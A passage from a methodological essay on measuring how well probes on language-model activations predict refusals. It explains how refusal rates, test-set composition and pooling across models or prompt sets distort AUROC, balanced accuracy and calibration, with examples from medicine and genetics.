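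Kazei trained and tested probes on PopQA itself, and they give similar figures without using error rates from another question set. The training and test sets had equal numbers of refusals and other replies, so each probe's accuracy is also its balanced accuracy. It was 86.3% for Qwen and 84.5% for Llama, although the Qwen figure comes from only 39 refusals. If each probe has the same error rate on refusals as on other replies, its precision at the model's real refusal rate would be about 10% for Qwen and 90% for Llama.

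*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a competition where eleven teams built systems to find early cancerous growths in images of the oesophagus. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the growths, its precision was 32.0% on the full test set, which had about seven healthy images for each one with a growth. When the organisers resampled the images to the ratio they expected in routine checks, 100 to 1, precision fell to 3.5%. Both precision figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 25% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.82. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that evaluations should always include precision at the hit rate that doctors need.

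When precision matters, the default threshold of 0.5 can be a better choice than the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. For the probe with normally distributed scores, that threshold was 0.017 at a refusal rate of 1.7%. In 1,000 prompts, it would catch 15 of the 17 refusals and raise 128 false alarms, for a precision of 10%. A threshold of 0.5 has a balanced accuracy of 0.624 and would catch only 4 refusals, but it would raise only about 2 false alarms, for a precision of 72%. An operator who wants to find nearly every refusal and can check 143 prompts would choose the lower threshold, while one who wants to act on alarms without checking them would choose 0.5.

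### When to report calibration

Choosing a threshold by its value, such as 0.5 or the refusal rate, makes sense only if the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the model refuses, so that it refuses 70% of the prompts scored 0.7, for example. To check this, researchers usually group prompts with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its prompts that the model refuses. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

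Neither a high AUROC nor good calibration guarantees the other. A probe that gave every prompt a score equal to the refusal rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Calibration should therefore be reported with AUROC rather than in place of it.

Calibration is worth reporting whenever someone will treat the score as a probability. An operator might do this to set the threshold based on how harmful each type of error is, estimate how many refusals to expect in a batch of prompts, or combine the score with other evidence. The order of the scores is enough for an operator who only wants to review the highest-scoring prompts first, or for a researcher who asks which of two probes separates refusals better.

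Gondil's results show the harm poor calibration can do. The scores were the models' ratings of their confidence that a prediction was right. The expected calibration error was 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.216 for Llama. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right, so a system could accept them and send the rest to a person. Llama gave the highest rating to 79.1% of its predictions, but only 76.3% of those were right, compared with 80.0% of its predictions overall. Keeping only the highest-rated predictions would have lowered Llama's accuracy, although its reported d-prime was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's.

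A probe that is calibrated at one refusal rate will not be calibrated at another. If only the refusal rate changes, and the scores within each class keep the same distribution, a simple correction restores the calibration:

new odds = old odds × (odds of refusal in the new setting) / (odds of refusal in the training data)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes this correction for medical tests and combines it with how bad each kind of error is. The user first corrects the probability for the new prevalence, then compares it with a threshold that depends only on the relative badness of the errors. Suppose the Qwen probe gives a prompt a refusal probability of 0.5 on ConfabQA, where the odds of refusal are 0.366. At a refusal rate of 1.7%, the odds of refusal are 0.017, so the corrected probability is about 0.045. If a missed refusal is nine times as bad as a false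 alarm, the threshold is 0.1 in both settings, so the probe should flag the prompt on ConfabQA but not in the new setting.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data when refusals are rare. A test set of 1,000 prompts with a refusal rate of 1.7% has only 17 refusals across all the score groups. Most of them will probably fall in a few groups, where one refusal more or less can noticeably change the observed rate. The expected calibration error for such a model can also be small merely because nearly all the scores and observed rates are close to zero. A table of the number of refusals in each group shows how much evidence there is at the scores where the operator would act.

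## When a change in refusal rate changes the scores after all

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are independent of the refusal rate only if the mix of prompts within each class stays the same and only the proportions of the two classes change. The correction for a new refusal rate requires the same condition. Two models that refuse different shares of the same prompts rarely meet it, so equally good probes can get different scores on them.

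### The exact condition

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves the result for any yes-or-no outcome. Let Y be the outcome, here refusal or non-refusal, and X the information the classifier uses, here the activations. Suppose P(Y) differs between two test sets, but P(X | Y), the distribution of activations within each class, is the same in both. A fixed classifier then has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets at every threshold, and so the same AUROC, because sensitivity depends only on the refusals and specificity only on the non-refusals. This also holds if just the classifier's scores, rather than the full activations, have the same distribution within each class.

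Random resampling meets the condition. Suppose a researcher randomly discards four in five of the 147 refusals in Kazei's Qwen test set. The remaining 29 or so are a random sample of the originals, so the probe should still flag about 83% of them. The standard error rises from 3 to 7 percentage points, but the estimate remains unbiased.

For balanced accuracy, the probe and its threshold must also stay the same. In simulations with data on 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, Li retrained the classifiers as random resampling of each class raised the share of people who reoffended from 8% to 83%. The AUROC of one classifier, a random forest, stayed between 0.70 and 0.79, but its sensitivity at the default threshold rose from almost zero to almost one.

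### Two models given the same prompts

A refusal rate can also change because the prompts change. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes sampling by label, as Li did, from sampling by features, such as collecting no data on children. Sampling by features can change the contents of both classes.

Van Amsterdam's analysis predicts which measures will then change. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms that the classifier uses. A clinic with more ill patients therefore has a different P(Y) but roughly the same P(X | Y), so AUROC stays fixed and calibration changes. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics come first and help cause the outcome. A clinic with different patients then has a different P(X), so calibration stays fixed and AUROC changes. Predicting a refusal from a prompt resembles prognosis, because the prompt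 comes first and helps cause the refusal.

A review of heart disease prediction models compared each model's AUROC in its original study with its AUROC in later ones. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 later studies tested diagnostic models.

Comparing two language models on the same prompts is even harder, because the relationship between prompts and refusals differs between the models. Van Amsterdam notes that neither AUROC nor calibration is then guaranteed to carry over from one model to the other.

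Suppose a strict model refuses everything that a lenient model refuses, plus some milder prompts. Those milder prompts are among the most harmful that the lenient model answers and among the least harmful that the strict model refuses. Moving them from the answered class to the refused class lowers the average harmfulness of both classes. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) makes a related point about screening molecules: when a continuous property is split into two classes, a shift in its distribution can change what each class contains.

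### A worked example

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Let each prompt have a harmfulness H that follows a standard normal distribution, and let a language model refuse every prompt with H above a cut-off T. The probe's score is:

S = 0.8 × H + 0.6 × noise

The noise is also standard normal and independent of H, so the score has a correlation of 0.8 with harmfulness. Only T changes between language models.

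To find the AUROC, draw two prompts at random. Let B be the probability that the model refuses the first prompt and that the first also has the higher score. Some of these pairs contain two refusals. Such pairs occur with probability r², where r is the refusal rate, and the first prompt has the higher score in half of them. Removing them leaves the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so:

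AUROC = (B − r²/2) / (r × (1 − r))

Numerical integration gives B = 0.3457 at a refusal rate of 50%, 0.0877 at 10% and 0.00963 at 1%. At 50%, AUROC also has an exact formula, 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(0.8/√2), which gives 0.883.

As before, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold on the probability of refusal equals the refusal rate. Among prompts with score t, harmfulness has a mean of 0.8t and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the probability of refusal is Φ((0.8t − T)/0.6). The refusal rate is Φ(−T). These are equal when t is half the cut-off T, so the best threshold on the score is T/2.

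| Refusal rate | Cut-off T | Mean harmfulness of refused prompts | Mean harmfulness of answered prompts | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | Balanced accuracy at a probability of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.883 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | −0.19 | 0.919 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | −0.03 | 0.968 | 0.910 | 0.558 |

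The probe measures harmfulness equally well in every row, but AUROC rises because the two classes move apart. When the model refuses half the prompts, the cut-off is where prompts are most common, and 38% of the answered prompts lie within half a standard deviation of it. That share falls to about 2% when the model refuses 1% of prompts. The pattern is symmetrical, so a model that refuses 99% of prompts has the same AUROC as one that refuses 1%.

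The last column falls because the default threshold is too high for a model that rarely refuses. AUROC and balanced accuracy at the default threshold therefore rank the three models in opposite orders.

Two test sets with the same refusal rate can give different AUROCs. If a researcher takes the model that refuses half the prompts and randomly discards refusals until they make up 1% of the test set, the AUROC stays at 0.883. A model that itself refuses 1% of prompts has an AUROC of 0.968. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much to correct a score.

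The AUROC of 0.968 correctly reflects that the lenient model's refusals are easier to rank above its non-refusals. This does not imply that the lenient model's activations carry more information about harmfulness.

### The same effect in medicine and genetics

Medical statisticians have described the same problem. *Variation of Sensitivity, Specificity, Likelihood Ratios and Predictive Values With Disease Prevalence* (Brenner and Gefeller, 1997) shows that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence when a disease is defined by a cutoff on a continuous measure, as high blood pressure is. A test with some measurement error is most often wrong about people near the cutoff, and the share of people near the cutoff depends on the population.

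Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use a similar approach in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. The spectrum effect is the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients, an idea they trace to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. In one simulation, they changed prevalence by shifting everyone's underlying value while keeping the disease cut-off fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30 percentage points. The two moved in opposite directions because the test's threshold stayed the same, whereas the table above uses the best threshold for each refusal rate.

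In a second simulation, the population had two separate peaks, one healthy and one ill, with few people near the cut-off. When 20% of people were ill in both simulations, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% in the second, compared with 85% and 95% in the first. A study can create this gap by recruiting ill people from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, which found that prevalence was associated with sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. These associations don't identify the cause, but they show that the usual assumption of fixed error rates often fails in practice.

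Geneticists have a formula for the effect. In *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) asked how well a perfect measure of genetic risk could predict disease. They assumed that a person becomes ill when their liability, which is part genetic and part environmental, exceeds a cut-off. Heritability is the genetic share of the variance in liability, so the correlation between genetic risk and liability is the square root of heritability. A heritability of 0.64 corresponds to the probe's correlation of 0.8.

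Wray and colleagues estimate the same heritability for colon cancer, which has a prevalence of 1.5%, and lupus, which has a prevalence of 0.03%. The highest possible AUROC is 0.96 for colon cancer and, after rounding, 1.00 for lupus. It is 0.92 for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that affects 11.8% of people, although the heritability of that disease is slightly higher, at 0.68.

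In the terms of the worked example, with ρ for the correlation and i and v for the mean harmfulness of refused and answered prompts, their approximation is:

AUROC ≈ Φ((i − v) × ρ / √(2 − ρ² × D)), where D = i × (i − T) + v × (v − T)

D accounts for each class having a narrower range of harmfulness than the full set of prompts. The formula gives 0.880, 0.916 and 0.967 for the three refusal rates, all within 0.004 of the exact values. *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence* also confirmed the formula by simulation for prevalences between 1% and 25%.

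The formula also works in reverse. With q for the number that satisfies Φ(q) = AUROC:

ρ² ≈ 2q² / ((i − v)² + q² × D)

Suppose two probes both have an AUROC of 0.90, one on a model that refuses half the prompts and the other on a model that refuses 1%. Their implied correlations with harmfulness are 0.84 and 0.61, so the first probe measures harmfulness much better. This conversion needs only the AUROC and the refusal rate, so it is a quick way to check published results. But it assumes that harmfulness is normally distributed and that the model refuses above a sharp cut-off, and neither is certain for language models.

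### Test sets full of borderline prompts

The scores can also change when the refusal rate doesn't. Take the model that refuses half of all prompts and use the same probe on three test sets, each with a refusal rate of 50%:

| Prompts in the test set | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only those within one standard deviation of the cut-off | 0.791 | 0.716 |
| All prompts | 0.883 | 0.795 |
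| Only those more than one standard deviation from the cut-off | 0.995 | 0.965 |

A test set of obviously dangerous and obviously harmless requests resembles the bottom row, and one built to find the limits of a model's refusals resembles the top row. Gondil's finding that models predict their own refusals less well on borderline requests fits this pattern. Mixing easy and hard prompt sets creates further problems.

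People who assemble a dataset can change a score without meaning to. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that clinicians who assemble a balanced dataset may discard trivial or ambiguous cases. Discarding trivial cases makes the test harder, and discarding ambiguous ones makes it easier. Ecologists have a similar problem with maps that predict where a species lives. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* that AUROC can change markedly if the analysis covers only part of the original region.

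### How well the cut-off model fits

Some evidence supports a scale of severity with a different cut-off for each model. *Generative Evaluation of Selective Refusal in Grounded Language Models* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the passages supplied with a question are flawed. (Its benchmark is called RefusalBench but is unrelated to the one by Weidener and colleagues.) Every model refused more often as the flaws became more severe. On one of its question sets, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions with the mildest flaws, while o4-mini refused 17.8%. The two models refused at similar rates when the flaws were most severe.

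But models can't all rank requests in exactly the same order of severity. If they did, a stricter model would refuse at least as much as a more lenient one at every level of severity. In Weidener and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 refused more benign requests than Claude Opus 4.6 but fewer dual-use ones.

More fundamentally, probes for refusal may not detect harmfulness at all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the last token of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated. Removing the formatting tokens also lowered the share of harmful instructions that Llama 3 8B refused from 96.0% to 58.9%.

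The size of the effect depends on what the probe reads. A probe that reads harmfulness makes most of its errors near the cut-off, as in the worked example. A probe that reads a decision the model has already made could give refusals the same distribution of scores whether the model refuses 1% of prompts or half of them, and AUROC would then not depend on the cut-off. Most probes for refusal use the last token of the whole prompt, so the real effect may be smaller than the calculated one.

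Kazei's PopQA results offer a rough comparison, though the relevant scale would be how little the model knows about a question, not how harmful the question is. If the correlation were 0.8 for both models, their refusal rates of 1.7% and 62.9% would give a best balanced accuracy of 0.90 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. Kazei's balanced samples gave 0.863 and 0.845, a much smaller gap. Balancing the samples made the proportions of refusals equal but could not make Qwen's few refusals resemble Llama's many. The smaller gap is weak evidence against a large effect, because Qwen's figure has a standard error of about four percentage points and its probe was trained on far fewer refusals.

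### Possible remedies

**Matching prompts by difficulty.** A researcher could give each model prompts that lie equally far from its own cut-off, but this requires a common measure of difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one from the responses of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Its statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, gives each prompt a difficulty and each language model an ability, and uses the gap between them to predict the response. Matching prompts on that gap would put each model's cut-off in the same place relative to its test prompts.

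This remedy assumes that the models order the prompts in roughly the same way, which the comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 gives reason to doubt. It also means testing the probes on different prompts, so differences in topic or wording could affect the result. The method gives no difficulty estimate for prompts that every model in the sample treats alike, because the researchers removed them before fitting.

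A simpler kind of matching keeps only the prompts that both models refuse or both answer. Each class then contains the same prompts for both models, but this discards every prompt on which the models differ, and those are the most informative. A probe can then score well without predicting anything specific to one model. With cut-offs at refusal rates of 50% and 10%, this matching would discard 40% of the prompts and give both models an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.883 and 0.919 on the full set.

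**Reporting by severity level.** Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend reporting a test's performance by subgroup and describing how severe the cases were. For refusals, a researcher could report AUROC separately for benign, borderline and dual-use requests. This assumes that the levels mean roughly the same thing for every model and that each level contains both refusals and non-refusals.

The second assumption often fails. Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use request in Weidener and colleagues' test, so AUROC is undefined for that level. In Gondil's study, the models refused 0.3% of the requests labelled borderline. A researcher can still report sensitivity on a level that the model always refuses, and the false positive rate on a level it always answers. I expect these rates to be more useful than a single matched score, because they show where a probe fails and require no assumption about how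 harmfulness is distributed.

A researcher can sample several replies to each prompt and train the probe to predict the share that are refusals. Prompts that the model refuses 45% and 55% of the time then have nearly the same target, whereas labelling each prompt as refused or answered would put them in opposite classes.

This assumes that the model's behaviour varies from one reply to the next. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that models which reason before answering become more consistent once their reasoning is fixed. Some of the variation therefore arises after the prompt, so a probe on the prompt can at best predict a probability. If a model almost always does the same thing with a given prompt, nearly every share will be 0 or 1, and the graded target will differ little from the yes-or-no label.

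Estimating the shares also takes many replies. With ten replies, the estimated share has a standard error of 16 percentage points if the model refuses the prompt half the time. Gondil used only three wordings of each request, so the share could normally be only zero, one third, two thirds or one. This weakens its conclusion that models rarely refuse a request about half the time, which it based on finding almost no refusal rates between 40% and 60%.

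The choice of prompts still affects the results when the target is graded. In the worked example, the correlation between the probe's score and harmfulness is 0.80 over all prompts but 0.58 over those within one standard deviation of the cut-off that gives a 50% refusal rate. Two models' correlations are therefore comparable only if the prompts cover a similar range for both.

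## Pooling prompt sets and models

Researchers often combine cases from several models or prompt sets and compute one score for all of them. When refusal rates differ between the groups, a classifier can score well just by recognising which group a case comes from.

### A score that only names the model

Suppose model A refuses 80 of 100 prompts and model B refuses 10 of the same 100. A classifier gives all of A's cases a score of 1 and all of B's a score of 0. Within each model every score is tied, so both within-group AUROCs are 0.5. Together the two models produce 90 refusals and 110 non-refusals, which make 9,900 pairs:

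| Refusal from | Non-refusal from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUROC for these pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 1,600 | 16.2% | 0.5 |
| A | B | 7,200 | 72.7% | 1 |
| B | A | 200 | 2.0% | 0 |
| B | B | 900 | 9.1% | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.854, the average of the last column weighted by the number of pairs. Three quarters of the pairs compare cases from different models, and the classifier ranks nearly all of those correctly.

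Pooled balanced accuracy is also 0.854. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the classifier flags all of A's cases and none of B's. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0 on A, and the reverse is true on B, so its balanced accuracy on each model is 0.5. But 80 of the 90 refusals come from A, where sensitivity is 1, so pooled sensitivity is 80/90. Similarly, 90 of the 110 non-refusals come from B, where specificity is 1, so pooled specificity is 90/110.

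### Splitting the pooled score

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula behind the table. For every choice of a group a for the refusal and a group b for the non-refusal, multiply three numbers, then add up the results:

pooled AUROC = sum of (share of refusals from a) × (share of non-refusals from b) × (probability that a refusal from a outscores a non-refusal from b)

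The terms where a and b are the same group contain the within-group AUROCs, and the others contain the cross-group comparisons. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the same weights as counts of pairs, as in the table. The share of within-group pairs shrinks as groups are added. With ten groups of equal size and equal refusal rates, one pair in ten compares two cases from the same group.

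Sudjianto and Liu (2025) apply this kind of split to models for credit approval and fraud detection in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They contrast AUROC with measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Each case contributes to the Brier score on its own, so the overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. AUROC is computed from pairs of cases, and a pair can span two groups, so the overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the groups' AUROCs.

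Pooling can inflate AUROC even without a classifier built to identify the model. Suppose models A and B each have their own probe, both with an AUROC of 0.76 and normally distributed scores of equal spread. If both probes are calibrated, their average predicted probabilities equal the models' refusal rates, 80% for A and 10% for B. Pooling these probabilities gives an AUROC of 0.92, although each probe's AUROC on its own model is still 0.76.

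Cross-validation can cause a similar problem, because a researcher fits a new classifier for each part of the data and the scores from different fits may be on slightly different scales. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, computed AUROC on seven datasets both by averaging over the separate parts and by pooling the scores. The best category of method was the same either way on six datasets. On the seventh, a set of long-text questions, a method called Gated Hybrid had the highest average AUROC, 0.731, but its pooled AUROC was 0.688, behind another method's 0.728.

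### Plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts

A common test of refusal probes mixes plainly harmful prompts, which the model nearly always refuses, with plainly harmless ones, which it nearly always answers. The two kinds of prompt then take the place of models A and B.

Suppose a model is given 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and refuses 475 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones. A detector of harmful topics that gives 1 to every harmful prompt and 0 to every harmless one has an AUROC and a balanced accuracy of 0.96 as a predictor of refusal. It is wrong about the 25 harmful prompts that the model answered and the 15 harmless ones that it refused, but these 40 prompts are too few to lower its score much.

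This matters because activations can carry information about harm separately from information about refusal, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures the two separately, using linear probes trained on harmful and harmless labels to test whether a model recognises harm, and a different score for how far the activations support a refusal. A probe could achieve a high AUROC on the mixed test by detecting either harm or refusal.

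Harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses distinguish a refusal predictor from a topic detector. Computing AUROC separately for harmful and harmless prompts uses these cases. The topic detector above would score 0.5 on both. A detector that also measured how harmful each prompt was could score higher, since models tend to refuse more harmful requests more often. A within-group AUROC above 0.5 is therefore necessary but not conclusive evidence of a refusal predictor.

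Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They wanted models to keep refusing when users raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. At a high temperature, models sometimes answer requests that they would refuse if they always picked the most probable word. One version of their method uses a probe on the last prompt token to predict whether the model would normally refuse. They trained the probe on 1,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and tested it on another 500, half harmful and half benign. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

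The harmful or benign label alone could not explain such a high score for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama refused 795 of another 2,000 prompts from the same source, again half harmful, so it must have answered at least 205 harmful ones. Even if all 795 refusals were of harmful prompts, the label would have an AUROC of only 0.915. Qwen3.5-9B refused 957 of the 2,000, so the label's AUROC could be as high as 0.979. The 0.992 scored by Qwen's probe is therefore much weaker evidence that the probe predicts anything beyond the label.

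Howard and colleagues also tried to predict refusals with a probe for detecting harmful prompts, the Truncated Polynomial Classifier. It uses the same token's activations and flags prompts that score above 0.5. The figures below, for Llama 3.1 8B, are calculated from their published error rates.

| Prompt set | Refused | Answered | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
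| WildJailbreak | 795 | 1,205 | 93.1% | 79.5% | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 212 | 238 | 73.6% | 99.2% | 0.864 |
| JailbreakBench | 103 | 97 | 100% | 22.7% | 0.613 |

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a benign one on a similar theme. The harm probe caught every refusal in that set but also flagged 75 of the 97 prompts that Llama answered. Across the seven models, it flagged 61% to 77% of the answered prompts. These results show how much a harm detector's apparent skill at predicting refusals depends on which harmless prompts the test contains. They do not show that the probe ranks these prompts badly, because a higher threshold might have reduced the false alarms.

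Grading prompts by harm does not guarantee enough informative cases. Gondil sorted 300 requests into five levels of harm, but the models refused almost none of the 100 in the middle level. Most of the useful comparisons within a level therefore probably come from the 50 requests one level up, labelled likely harmful. Whether a prompt is informative depends on how the model responds, so a researcher has to run the model to find out.

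### Higher or lower than either group

Pooled AUROC can be higher than the AUROC of every group in the pool. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to find breast cancer in images from the United States and the United Kingdom. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the American test images and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on both together. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American examinations and 31.4% of the British ones, because the British collection deliberately included more cancers.

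The network had learned to give British images higher scores. About 77% of the pairs in the combined set compared a British cancer with a healthy American examination, and the published figures imply that the network scored the cancer higher in about 98% of these. It scored the cancer higher in only about 61% of the pairs that compared an American cancer with a healthy British examination, but these pairs made up 1.5% of the total.

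Tsue and colleagues then retrained the network, drawing cancers and healthy examinations equally from the two countries. AUROC rose to 0.861 on the American images and 0.918 on the British ones, but pooled AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. Selecting a network by pooled AUROC would therefore have meant choosing the original, which was worse in both countries.

They also ran a simulation with two datasets that had the same AUROC. When the classifier gave higher scores to the dataset with more positive cases, pooling raised AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.85 in one example. When it gave higher scores to the dataset with fewer positives, pooling lowered AUROC. Even when the datasets have equal shares of positives, a large difference in scores between them lowers the pooled AUROC. For the two probes with an AUROC of 0.76, raising all of one model's scores by two standard deviations would reduce the pooled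 AUROC to 0.69 if both models refused half their prompts.

The effect can be much smaller. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect answers containing claims that the supplied documents do not support. The answers came from six language models, and the probes used the activations of a separate model that read the answers. The share of answers with unsupported claims ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled answers, and its AUROC averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each of the six models.

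Only about 14% of the pairs in the pooled figure compare two answers from the same model, but the cross-model pairs explain only part of the 0.037 gap between the pooled figure and the plain average. The rest arises because the plain average gives GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on which the probe did worst, the same weight as each of the other four models. Weighting each model by its number of pairs raises the average to 0.868, and comparisons between models account for the remaining gap of 0.026.

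The same answers also belong to three tasks, and the share of unsupported answers ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across them. MiniCheck, an existing checker, had an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.605 on the individual tasks but 0.663 on all three combined. Much of its modest pooled score therefore seems to come from distinguishing between the tasks.

### Winning every task and losing the mixture

Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers, even if one of them is better in every group. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct an extreme case with three groups, each half positive. Classifier X gives the negatives and positives scores of 4 and 5 in the first group, 8 and 9 in the second, and 12 and 13 in the third. It is perfect within every group. Between groups it always favours the later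 one, so it is right about half the cross-group pairs. With equal groups its pooled AUROC is:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.667

Classifier Y does not use group membership and has an AUROC of 0.708 on any mixture. X has a higher AUROC than Y in each group and also on every mixture of two groups, where X's AUROC is at least 0.75. Y has the higher AUROC only when all three groups are present in similar amounts, so checking the groups singly or in pairs would miss the reversal.

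To see how often this happens in practice, Movahhedrad and colleagues audited 35 published uncertainty scores, which are meant to indicate when a language model's answer is likely to be wrong. They used 11,019 answers by one model, Stable LM 2 12B, on four question-answering tasks. For each of the 595 pairs of scores, they picked the winner on half the data and checked it on the other half. In the second half, 239 winners had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, but 66 of those had the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks.

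One of the reversals involved the probability the model gave to its whole answer and a score based on how far several sampled answers agreed in meaning. The probability score was ahead by at least 0.014 on each of the four tasks and by 0.080 on an equal mixture of them, but it was behind by 0.079 on the mixture chosen to test it.

All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its task, so the reversals occurred because scores were higher on some tasks than on others. Many also depended on how the answers were marked. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. The search covered every possible mixture, including some that no user would meet, so 66 out of 239 is not an estimate of how often a published ranking is wrong.

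In a second test, they compared four ways of detecting errors by an image classifier on corrupted photographs. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one method won on all four families of corruption, and it stayed ahead under every mixture of the families. Pooling therefore doesn't always change a ranking, but it can do so even when one method wins in every group.

The mix of cases within a class can also change. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a perfect check for one kind of failure can get a lower AUROC because the system it checks has improved. If the system stops making the failures that the check detects, most of the remaining failures are of other kinds. A probe for safety refusals could likewise seem to get worse if a new version of a model refused more questions because it didn't know the answer.

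### When pooling is the right choice

Comparisons between groups should count when an operator has to rank cases from different groups together. Suppose someone wants to read refusals by models A and B but has time for only 100 of the 200 cases. Reading all of A's cases would find 80 of the 90 refusals. A score based only on which model produced the case is therefore useful, and its pooled AUROC of 0.854 correctly reflects that. The same applies to a monitor that uses one threshold for every model, provided that the test contains models and prompts in the proportions the monitor will encounter.

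The usual alternative is to compute AUROC in each group and average the results. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider this appropriate when the scores will rank cases only within a group, since the average leaves out all comparisons between groups. The average can therefore be high even when pooled performance is poor. For example, if two probes each ranked their own model's prompts perfectly, but all of B's scores were higher than all of A's, the average would be 1. The pooled AUROC would be 0.27, and no shared threshold would give a balanced accuracy above 0.59.

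Kallus and Zhou found a less extreme case in data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained their own classifier on these data to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white ones. A court that used one ranking for everybody would also be relying on comparisons between the two groups. The classifier ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white violent reoffender only 60.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% when the races were reversed.

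An average also gives a group with few positive cases the same influence as one with many. GPT-4 produced only 42 unsupported answers in the test by Rathmayr and colleagues, and the 95% interval for their best combined detector on those answers runs from 0.807 to 0.930. That uncertain figure counts for a sixth of the average. A model that refuses nothing has no AUROC, so the researcher must leave it out or report it separately.

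Converting scores to ranks within each group, as in the audit, keeps the cross-group comparisons but changes what they mean. Any threshold then flags the same share of each model's prompts, which makes no sense when one model refuses 80% of them and the other 10%. Even perfect probes for A and B would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.75 after this conversion. The conversion is a good test of whether differences in scale caused a reversal, but the resulting AUROC is a poor estimate of how a monitor would perform.

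Neither pooling nor averaging makes probes on different language models directly comparable. Movahhedrad and colleagues restrict their method to scores that predict the same outcome, and warn that error detectors attached to different base models generally predict different outcomes. Refusal probes on Llama and Qwen also predict different outcomes, because the two models refuse different questions. If the Llama probe has the higher AUROC, it may be a better probe, or Llama's refusals may be easier to predict.

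## Errors and ambiguity in refusal labels

Two models can also seem to refuse different questions because a judge labelled their replies inconsistently. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are calculated as if every label were correct, so a wrong label can make a good prediction count as an error or a bad one count as a success.

### Keywords, classifiers and judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of chatbots, lists three automatic ways to find refusals: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", running a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model. People can also label replies, but this is slow, so researchers mostly use human labels to check the automatic ones.

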